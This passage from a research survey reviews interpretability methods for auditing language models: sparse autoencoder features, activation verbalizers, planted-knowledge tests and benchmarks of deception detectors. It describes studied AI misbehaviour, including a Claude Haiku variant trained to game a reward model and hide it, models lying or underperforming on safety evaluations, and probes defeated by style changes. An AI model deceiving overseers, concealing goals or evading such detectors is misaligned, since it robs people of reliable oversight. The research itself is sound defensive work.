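Chanin and colleagues describe a related failure, which they call feature absorption. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a feature detected words beginning with "s" fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", although the model can spell that word and a linear probe detected its first letter. A separate feature for the word "short" carried that information instead.

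The penalty on total strength explains why. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" each have length 1 and lie at right angles, and that rebuilding the activation for "short" takes a strength of 1 on each. The penalty is then 2λ. If training instead turns the "short" feature's direction halfway towards "starts with S", that feature can rebuild the same activation alone, with a strength of √2. The penalty falls to about 1.41λ and the rebuilt activation is just as accurate. This works because "short" always begins with "s", so the original "short" direction never occurs without the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with artificial data. An autoencoder recovered four known features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

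They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, several hundred in all, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. This could be a serious problem for a readout. Lies about money are always lies, just as "short" always begins with "s", so a feature that seems to track lying could fail to activate on financial lies because a narrower feature has absorbed them. Checking only the passages where the first feature is active would not reveal the gap.

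A label also often fails to identify a single feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analyzed 722 features hand-labeled by experts in two models. Of these, 82.1 per cent shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labeled "plural nouns". Picking out one feature from 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, and the average label supplied 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

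A label shared by several features can still be specific enough for some purposes. The "plural nouns" features came from two models and 18 layers, but a reader who wants to know only whether a model is processing a plural noun may not care which of them is active. The shared label omits important information when the features differ in content. The experts noted that some of these features were active in algebra and others in scientific writing or in several languages, which the label doesn't show.

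Detection tests can't reveal this problem, because "plural nouns" may predict each of the 101 features well. McCann proposes giving the judge pairs of passages, one that activates the feature and one that activates a similar feature instead. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Features compared with plain probes

If a dictionary isolates the concepts a model uses, its features should detect those concepts at least as well as probes trained to do so. So far, features have mostly done worse or no better. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling task, no autoencoder's features matched the linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared features with other methods on 113 datasets and found that features offered little advantage. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested a new kind of autoencoder on the same datasets and found it only marginally better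 than older ones, which fits that result.

The same gap appears outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studied a model trained on physics data. A linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of particles with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single feature passed the validation tests for that task. The paper notes that the comparison is uneven, because the probe had labeled examples and could combine all 256 numbers in the activation, while the autoencoder learned its features without labels.

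Researchers usually use labels to choose which autoencoder feature to test, and with tens of thousands of candidates, some will fit the labels by chance. A feature can therefore mislead researchers even though the autoencoder was trained without labels and couldn't learn the quirks of a labeled dataset, as a probe can. Korznikov and colleagues chose the single best feature for tasks such as identifying a text's language or topic. At one setting, an autoencoder with entirely random directions reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. Guessing would give 0.50.

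A failed search for a feature doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, dictionary size or training text. In the physics model, the probe showed that the information was present even though no single feature captured it.

### What careful validation can establish

Researchers can accept most of these results and still defend dictionary features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. Some labels may be accurate even if the average label is poor, and someone who wants to read a particular state needs only a few features that work.

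*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends testing a label on new passages that fit it and on hard negatives, which resemble those passages but lack the property. It also recommends choosing controls that match the claim. For example, a feature that supposedly tracks a grammatical form should stay active when the words change, but a feature for one word need not. For a feature labeled "suspects a test", good hard negatives would be exam questions that a user has plainly asked for help with.

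Recent papers also propose better ways to write labels. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had AI agents propose competing labels and write prompts to decide between them. The resulting labels were more precise and easier to refute than those a model wrote in one attempt. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free text with a structured language, and labels written in it were as accurate as ordinary ones and more consistent. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write a label from the feature's direction alone, without any example passages. The label therefore doesn't depend on the passages that activate the feature most strongly, but it still comes from a fluent language model and needs the same checks as any other.

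Validation is better at showing that a feature is right when active than at showing that it is active whenever it should be. According to Chanin and colleagues, the more rigorous earlier studies measured only whether features were right when active. In their own results, features in very sparse dictionaries were seldom active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, which suggests that being right when active is easier to achieve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise mention that features have unpredictable gaps in coverage, a drawback compared with their text descriptions.

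A well-tested feature can therefore support a positive reading much better than a negative one. If a feature labeled as suspicion of being tested had passed checks on hard negatives and was active in the blackmail scenario, that would be good evidence that the activation contained information about being tested. If the feature was inactive, the model might still have represented the suspicion through another feature, or in a part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

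## Planted-knowledge experiments: whether text readouts report the model or the reader

A sparse autoencoder produces features that someone else has to label, whereas a verbalizer receives a target model's activations and writes its own sentences. A correct sentence may draw on the target model's knowledge or the verbalizer's own. Researchers can tell which by planting knowledge in the target model alone.

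### What planted knowledge can show

Suppose researchers write a biography of an invented man, including his favorite food, and train a model on it. They then give the model a prompt containing only his name, and pass the model's activations to a verbalizer that has never processed the biography. If the verbalizer names the right food, it either got the answer from the activations or guessed. Guessing is easy to account for, since with ten possible foods it would succeed about one time in ten.

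The test works only if the target model has learned the fact, the prompt doesn't reveal it, and the verbalizer can't supply it on its own. Even then, a wrong answer is hard to interpret. The model may not recall the man's favorite food while it processes his name, in which case the activation doesn't contain it. Or the activation may contain the food in a form that the verbalizer can't put into words.

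The same precaution applies when a model reports on itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did at least as well, so the models could have succeeded without access to their internal states.

### Questions that the prompt already answers

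*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines a common test of verbalizers, which has a weakness that many such tests share. The test covers six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or the company that makes a product. The target model processes a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the verbalizer has to answer "dollar" from the model's activations.

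They tried a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations, and Patchscopes, which inserts a single activation into an ordinary copy of the model and requires no training. As an input-only baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, but no activations. The table shows average accuracy on the six kinds of fact.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
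| Trained verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The trained verbalizer did no better than a model that had only the text. The verbalizer never received the text, so it had to get the country from the activations, but it could then supply the currency from its own weights.

To check whether the questions could be answered from the input text alone, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct that text from the target model's activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstruction. Llama's accuracy averaged 0.64, compared with 0.61 for the trained verbalizer on activations from the same layer. A correct answer on this test therefore shows what text the target model processed, but may not show anything the model added to it.

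### Facts about invented people

Li and colleagues then built a test that does require the target model's own knowledge. They invented people, gave each a country and a favorite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and trained target models on their biographies. In the original version of the biographies, the attributes fitted the people's names, so a typically Italian name might belong to someone from Italy. In the shuffled version, they reassigned the attributes so that names gave no clue. In the fantasy version, they invented the attributes as well as the people.

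The trained verbalizer apparently inferred its answers from the names rather than from the target's knowledge. On the original version, it named the right country 72 per cent of the time, twice the score of a model that had only the text, but on the shuffled version its score fell to 3 per cent. When it received activations from a model trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones that model had learned.

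On the fantasy version, the trained verbalizer and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six attributes, although the target model had learned the facts. These scores may overstate the problem, because a verbalizer could only succeed by producing the name of a food or country it had never come across. A verbalizer might still be able to report planted knowledge made up of familiar words.

The researchers next trained the verbalizer on the fantasy facts. This version of the test had 200 people and at most ten options for each attribute. They compared a target model that had learned the facts with one that had not:

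| Method | Target had learned the facts | Target had not |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer | 15–33%, average 24% | 12–45%, average 27% |
| Patchscopes | 18–47%, average 35% | 24–50%, average 37% |

The verbalizers answered correctly in 12 to 50 per cent of cases when the target lacked the relevant knowledge. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. That is slightly too strict, because picking one of ten options at random would be right about 10 per cent of the time, and Patchscopes gets many attempts at each question. But on average both methods did at least as well when the target lacked the knowledge as when it had it, so their scores were not evidence that they had read that knowledge from the target.

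These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly asked factual questions, so larger verbalizers might do better. Li and colleagues still consider verbalizers promising and suggest a fairer test. Researchers would collect prompts that the target and the verbalizer answer differently. If the verbalizer switched to the target's answer after receiving the target's activations, that would be good evidence that it was reporting the target.

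### Secret words and stated confidence

Verbalizers have done better when the planted knowledge is a familiar word. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used target models trained to hint at a secret word, one of 20 possible words, without ever writing it. The target processed a prompt such as "Hint me", and an activation oracle, a verbalizer that answers questions, had to name the word from the activations alone. Without the activations, no method could be right more than one time in 20.

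The experiment tested four oracles on 6,000 combinations of word, prompt and question. Each oracle either wrote its answer freely or scored all 20 words and chose the most probable.

| Target model | Free answer | Choice from 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

All these scores are well above 5 per cent, and the secret word was never in the text, so the oracles must have got information about it from the activations. This is the clearest evidence that a verbalizer can report something about a model that nobody could learn from the prompt.

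The oracles also had more information than their free answers showed. Nearly all the wrong free answers contained none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote something like "secret" or "password", or nothing at all. When they had to choose from the list on those same trials, they picked the right word in a third to a half of them. A failed free answer is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks the content.

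An auditor looking for an unknown aim has no such list and has to decide which free-form answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues found that the oracle's stated confidence was useless for this. It was 100 per cent on essentially every trial for Gemma-2-9B, and for Qwen3.6-27B it was higher on average when the answer was wrong.

It worked much better to ask the same question 20 times, with some randomness in the answers, and use the share of answers that agreed as the confidence. In one case, the oracle reported complete confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but the agreement was 75 per cent for the right one and 10 per cent for the wrong one. Across the four oracles, a correct answer had higher agreement than an incorrect one 72 to 89 per cent of the time. The agreement still differed from the actual accuracy by an average of 6 to 18 percentage points. Researchers could reduce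 this error by adjusting the amount of randomness, and they needed only five known secret words to do so.

Confidence scores were most useful when the oracle chose its answer from the list. Among the more confident half of those answers, at least nine in ten were correct for every oracle. But the list always contained the right word. If an auditor gave an oracle a list of suspected motives, it would still rate one as the most probable even if the model had none of them.

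Success also depended on which layer the oracle read. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41 per cent with activations from three-quarters of the way through the model, but only 6 per cent from halfway. Some secret words were about ten times easier to recover than others. Average accuracy on this task is therefore a poor guide to how well an oracle would recover a different piece of hidden knowledge.

### From activation to text and back

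The verbalizer that described the blackmail test is one part of a natural language autoencoder. The other part is a second network that rebuilds activations from the verbalizer's descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both networks as copies of the target model, but the second keeps only the layers up to the one being studied. The verbalizer first learns to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and the second network uses the same summaries to learn to turn text into activations. The two networks then train together to reduce the error in the rebuilt activations.

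The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average of all activations. If the rebuilt activations have 30 per cent of the error that h̄ would give, the fraction is 0.7. With the summaries alone, the fraction reaches 0.3 or 0.4, roughly half its final value.

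This measure does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early runs that skipped the summaries, the verbalizer sometimes produced garbled text while the fraction kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the text from their finished verbalizers carried information in a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so the second network was evidently relying mostly on the meaning of the text.

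The descriptions still contain many confabulations. When another model checked the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims against the text, about 64 per cent of claims about themes passed, compared with 28 per cent of those that named an entity and 24 per cent of those about finer details, such as quotations. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. The ten readings are not independent, because neighboring activations contain much of the same information and the same verbalizer describes them all. But a detail that the verbalizer makes up for one token is less likely to reappear at the next. Deleting a true claim from a description also tended to worsen the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one, but not reliably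 enough to show whether a particular claim was true.

One result came close to a planted-knowledge test by accident. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began its reply in Russian. Across five such cases, each in a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never any other foreign language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data, and later found prompts in it that someone had translated into English without translating the responses.

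Someone who saw only the English prompt would have had little reason to predict a Russian reply, so the descriptions seem to have revealed something about the model that was not obvious from the text. This evidence is more persuasive than a plausible description of a contrived scenario, because the model's later output showed which language was right.

### An audit of a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their method on the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim of getting high scores from the reward model. To plant this aim, earlier researchers had first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 preferences reward models supposedly share, such as one for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

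An AI agent had to investigate the model and explain its odd behavior. The agent succeeded if it found that the model treated these preferences as known flaws in reward models. Agents with a verbalizer could succeed without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned known reward-model biases. Agents with sparse autoencoder features found individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

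The researchers trained the verbalizer only on general text, without the fictional documents. But it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained the planted knowledge. The test therefore doesn't meet the condition that the verbalizer must not know the answer. When a description mentioned the Oxford study, the verbalizer might have recalled it from its own weights instead of finding it in the activation.

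One detail suggests that the activations did matter. Descriptions from verbalizers trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, although they often mentioned the particular preferences. If the descriptions had come only from the verbalizer's memory, the choice of layer should have made little difference. A stronger test would start the verbalizer from a copy of Haiku 3.5 made before anyone planted the aim.

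For an audit, the source may not matter much. The verbalizer inherited its knowledge from the target model, so even a recalled fact would be a useful clue about what the target had learned. But it would not be evidence that the target was thinking about reward models when it wrote the recipe.

Another way to look for planted knowledge is to describe only what training changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this for models with planted words by subtracting the original model's activations from the trained model's. In its control analysis, descriptions rarely mentioned words planted in other models, unless those words were generic. For Qwen2.5-7B, 40 per cent of the descriptions of models with other planted words mentioned "book". Even if every description of the model trained on "book" contained the word, a mention would be only 2.5 times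 as likely for that model as for the others.

### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

High reconstruction scores don't show that descriptions are true, as Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose someone swaps the words "trademark" and "copyright" in every description and makes the second network swap them back before rebuilding the activation. The rebuilt activations will be exactly the same, but a person who reads the descriptions literally will be misled. The same holds for any consistent exchange of one text for another, so no score based only on reconstruction can guarantee that the text is true.

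Although the proof doesn't show that this happens in practice, an experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï summarizes, shows that something similar can. They trained two natural language autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from deliberately false ones. A language model then judged how many claims in the descriptions the trained autoencoders produced were plausible.

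| Starting summaries | Variance explained | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The verbalizer that started from false summaries supported reconstructions almost as good as the ordinary verbalizer's, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Training for reconstruction barely corrected those claims, and it made the ordinary verbalizer's claims less plausible. A false description can still help the second network if it is consistently false in the same way. If the verbalizer always described recipes as texts about dogs, for example, the network could learn that "dogs" means a recipe.

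The experiment doesn't show that descriptions of larger models are mostly false, because Qwen2.5-7B is a small model and nobody would normally start from false summaries. Even the ordinary Qwen verbalizer was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, whose claims about themes were usually right. But larger models still have the underlying problem, because their verbalizers train for the same objective. The steady rate of false claims in the Claude verbalizers suggests that reconstruction training does little to make descriptions more truthful. The Opus 4.6 verbalizer also had the lowest variance explained of the three Claude verbalizers, yet it did best on four of five tests of how informative the descriptions were.

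Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions help a reader tell a true account of a conversation from a similar false one. For each of about 100 conversations, a model wrote short true accounts and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two claims changed. A judge model then tried to pick the true account using either the verbalizer's description or the conversation itself. Because some false accounts look suspicious on their own, the study measured how much better the judge did with the right description than with a description of another conversation, with 100 per cent meaning perfect performance.

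The descriptions gave an improvement of 12 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 per cent for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92 to 100 per cent from the conversations themselves. The descriptions usually contained too little to establish whether a particular claim about a conversation was true, but they were quite good at showing which conversation an activation came from. When the false accounts described other conversations, the judge ranked the true account above a false one about 86 per cent of the time for Qwen.

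Those accounts concerned the text, which anyone could check, but a further test concerned the model's own processing. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, then ran each question again without the hint to see whether it had changed the answer. A linear probe on the activations could partly distinguish cases where the hint had changed the answer from cases where it had not, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma.

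None of the more than 1,000 descriptions mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that the model was about to answer. The test covered only the token just before the answer, so descriptions of other tokens might have mentioned the hint. Still, a description can omit information that a simple probe can find in the activation, so an omission is not evidence that the information is absent.

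### How accuracy falls as detail increases

A verbalizer's accuracy can fall quickly within a single text, as a test on medical notes shows. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared three existing verbalizers with a new method, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. The new method first reconstructs the text, then has a separate model answer questions from the reconstruction. The researchers trained the method to prefer reconstructions that preserved the gist, the details, and the names and numbers.

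| Patient detail | No information | Existing verbalizers | New method before preference training | New method afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex correct | 70% | 99–100% | 96% | 70% |
| Age correct within two years | 20% | 32–39% | 49% | 27% |
| Name correct | 0% | 1–9% | 0% | 3% |
| Wrong name given | 0% | 87–99% | 6% | 10% |

The existing verbalizers almost always got the patient's sex right but rarely got the name. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because there are many more possible names than sexes. Even the age readings contained some information, since they were right more often than guesses made without the note. The larger problem is that the verbalizers gave a name even when they couldn't recover it, and the names given by the best of them were right only about 9 per cent of the time.

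The new method usually left the name out. After preference training it gave fewer correct names than the best existing verbalizer, but about 23 per cent of the names it did give were right, a rough figure based on only about 30 names. The training made the method much better at recovering the gist of a text, but its answers about the patient's sex became no better than guesses made without the note. Zhao and colleagues suggest this happened because the rewards rarely depended on such details. A verbalizer can therefore become more accurate on average while getting worse at the specific detail an investigator wants.

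These results concern the text the model processed, which should be the easiest content to recover, and they fit the pattern in the Opus 4.6 descriptions. Specific claims about what a model is thinking therefore need separate evidence. The secret-word experiments show that such evidence is possible, since the oracles gave specific answers and agreement across repeated answers helped identify the correct ones.

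Comparing different kinds of verbalizer is also an imperfect check. When Denamganaï compared an activation oracle with a natural language autoencoder on the same Gemma activations, their outputs shared only a minority of concepts. The low overlap may partly reflect how the study used the oracle, which received only the general request "Describe this text" and activations from a layer it wasn't trained on. The two tools could also have correctly described different parts of the same activation. A concept that appears in both outputs is more credible than one that appears in only one, but both tools could have inferred it from the same prompt.

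## Benchmark tests of deception detectors

A verbalizer describes an activation in sentences, while a deception detector reduces it to a score. Reading that score as deception is still a strong claim, because a model deceives only if it believes one thing and tries to make someone believe another. Researchers have tested many detectors on honest and deceptive replies, and the results range from almost perfect to worse than guessing.

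### What a report of deception claims

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) starts from the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver also believes to be false. Under this definition, calling a model's reply deceptive means claiming that the model believes something, that its reply conflicts with this belief through what it states or leaves out, and that it intends to mislead the reader. Because it is disputed whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions, the paper also gives a looser definition, under which a system deceives if its behavior causes false beliefs and occurs because those beliefs serve its goals.

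A true statement can deceive. In *Bronston v. United States*, an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that the company had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it gave the false impression that he had never had a personal Swiss account.

A perfect detector would have flagged that answer, but the examiner still would not have known what Bronston was hiding or why. If a detector flags a model's ten-sentence reply, the user still doesn't know which sentence is misleading, what the model believes instead, or what its goal is.

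An investigator can get a more specific reading by asking a more specific question. If a model denies having a particular goal and the detector correctly flags the denial as a lie, the investigator learns that the model believes it has that goal. The detail comes from the question, as it does when investigators show a suspect a particular knife and look for the P300 brain wave. The method works only if someone already suspects the goal.

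### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

Much later work builds on the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed for Llama-3.3-70B in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. Goldowsky-Dill's team told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserted the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They ignored the last five tokens of each statement, so a typical example stopped at "The blue whale is the". Because the replies were identical, the probe could not separate the two groups by wording or truth and had to detect some effect of the instruction.

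Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe in scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses one of them, in which the model acts as a trading bot and receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information. In other scenarios the model plays a role or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, and its published hit rate was at least 96 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

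*Did you lie?* corrected how the released code set the cut-off, and the hit rate on the role-playing scenarios fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves noted that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could alter the hit rate considerably.

The 1 per cent false positive rate measures how often ordinary chat would set off the probe, because the researchers chose the cut-off using replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests unrelated to deception. It doesn't measure how often an honest reply would set off the probe when the model has a reason to lie, which is when a false accusation is most likely to matter.

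Natarajan and colleagues found false positives of this kind in a probe they trained on Gemma 2 9B with the same instructions. In one scenario, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked about software faults in the 737 MAX. The probe flagged the model's answer even though it was truthful. It also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. If the false positive rate in tempting scenarios were 10 per cent, a flag there would have a likelihood ratio of about 10 instead of 96.

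### How much the training examples matter

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out what determines a probe's performance. They varied the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the set of facts, and the layer and tokens from which the probe read activations. The instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC, and the other three factors together explained about 6 per cent. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0 per cent.

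They conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive, because the results depend heavily on the kind of deception in the instructions and hardly at all on the subject of the statements. But the share of variance a factor explains depends on how widely the researchers varied it. All their training texts were short facts, and a mixture of facts, fiction and computer logs might have made the text look much more important. A probe that only detected traces of the instruction's wording would also depend heavily on the instruction.

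The signal these probes detect differs between kinds of deception. With the original instructions, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten test datasets. They scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they say in neutral conditions. The best single replacement for the original instructions averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave an average of 0.797, which overstates performance because nobody could make that choice in advance.

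Natarajan and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test with new scenarios for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. The probe trained for a particular kind beat the original probe for 12 of the 16 and ranked among the top three for eight, compared with about three expected by chance. Someone who knows what kind of deception to expect can build a better detector, but often not the best one available.

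Changes in writing style can also defeat a probe. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested models from the Gemma 3 family and found that detection was nearly perfect on clean data but collapsed when the style changed. Probes trained on a wider range of styles recovered almost all of the lost performance, even on styles they had not been trained on. The original probes therefore failed because their training data was too narrow, not because the activations lacked the information.

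In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer whether they had lied, instead of fitting a probe. For the Gemma 3 models, training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in the training data. On other kinds, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not close the gap.

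Detectors transferred in only a few cases, all between lies that looked alike. For example, a detector trained on cases where a model falsely denied being able to draw with text characters also worked when a model pretended to be bad at chess. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection competition in July 2026, tried hundreds of detector variants on more than 30 datasets. It later retested five linear probes. Each worked very well on some datasets, but on at least one other it scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies, by a statistically significant margin. Reversing the probe's scores would correct this, but a user would need labeled examples from the new setting to know that the scores needed reversing.

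*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that ambiguous training labels can cause a probe's readings to reverse, which can look as though the model has hidden the truth. In a simple game, a prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish "the value is 1" from "the correct move is to say 1", because the two labels are identical in every example. With a rival, the labels are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for the true value is a, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − a.

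For a version of Gemma 2 9B that always lied to rivals, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had twice as many training examples, including labeled lies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Its score does show that the true value could still be read from the activations. But the prompt had stated that value, so the probe may have recovered a copy of the input rather than something the model believed.

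### Misleading statements that are not false

Some detectors look for statements that a model represents as false, so they would miss an answer like Bronston's. Berger tested this with 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and an answer that was misleading but not false. For example, a model asked what a hippopotamus eats could mislead by replying that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope. Berger trained linear truth probes for three models, using true and false statements either alone or as answers in a short dialogue.

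| Model and training data | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, bare statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B, bare statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B, dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B, bare statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B, dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |

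The probes trained on bare statements missed about half of the misleading answers. Those trained on dialogues caught more and flagged fewer honest answers, although their training included no misleading truths. Berger suggests that training on dialogues may have helped these probes detect deceptiveness as well as falsehood.

A simpler explanation is that the probes detected answers that didn't fit the question. The remark about predators doesn't answer the question of what a hippopotamus eats, and the model may also assign a low probability to a false answer. Berger supplied the answers in this test, so the models were not deceiving anyone. In a separate experiment, the models were asked to mislead without lying, and Mistral 7B picked the misleading answer less often than chance. Yet its dialogue probe flagged 82 per cent of the misleading answers, so the probe can't have been detecting Mistral's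 own plan to mislead.

AI agents present the same difficulty. In *AgentDecept*, the probe for false claims caught 56.8 per cent of its target runs at a nominal false positive rate of 2 per cent. A combined detector that also covered concealment and evasive wording caught only 35.9 per cent. Omissions are also hard to label, since the labeller must know what the model should have disclosed. *Beyond Liars' Bench* left omissions and exaggerations out of its first tests because the full truth was often unavailable.

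### Why it is hard to label a lie

Testing a deception detector requires replies that researchers know to be honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the field does not have enough such replies. A false answer may be a mistake, or a habit with no plan to mislead. For instance, researchers have trained a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden, whether or not it has any idea what its owner will believe.

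One test is to change what the listener believes. If the dog keeps whining at a plainly skeptical owner, it has probably learned a habit, whereas a bluffing poker player would change tactics against an opponent who wasn't fooled. Researchers can run similar tests on a language model by changing the prompt, but this may also alter what the model believes or how it interprets its instructions.

Role-play is a common source of supposed lies in these benchmarks. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent with a reason to conceal a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. MASK would label the reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation. If it was writing a story, it may not have been trying to deceive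 anyone, even though its character lied.

Prompts can also change a model's beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect was much weaker. They think the first prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

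Even a deliberately wrong answer can be an attempt to follow instructions. In an early version of one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help to build a bioweapon, and demanded only a letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. A model that wanted to fool the user would not have admitted this.

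A partial solution is to ignore intent and look for statements the model believes are false. Kretschmar and colleagues took this approach in LIARS' BENCH (2025). They asked a model the same question several times without any pressure to lie, and counted a later reply as a lie if it contradicted the model's consistent answer. EleutherAI objects that this definition includes replies that mislead nobody. In one example, the model correctly says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and says that Ankara is in Luxembourg.

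Many of these labels can be wrong. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after another model checked the candidate lies with full information. *Did you lie?* used a model to check the answer key for one part of LIARS' BENCH. The model's judgments differed from the key for 13 per cent of the replies labeled honest and 34 per cent of those labeled lies. If the model was right and that 34 per cent were not lies, a perfect detector would appear to catch only 66 per cent of the lies.

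Detectors' accuracy was close to chance in many LIARS' BENCH settings. That may mean the detectors failed, or that some of the models were not lying. *Did you lie?* points out that any attempt to settle this is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can already expose.

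The paper's solution was to train 13 models that stated a hidden belief in their written reasoning and denied it in their replies. One reasoned that the user was female and then claimed not to know the user's gender. The table compares these models with the same base models lying because a prompt encouraged them to. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the detector flags and the share of honest replies it leaves unflagged, so guessing scores 0.50.

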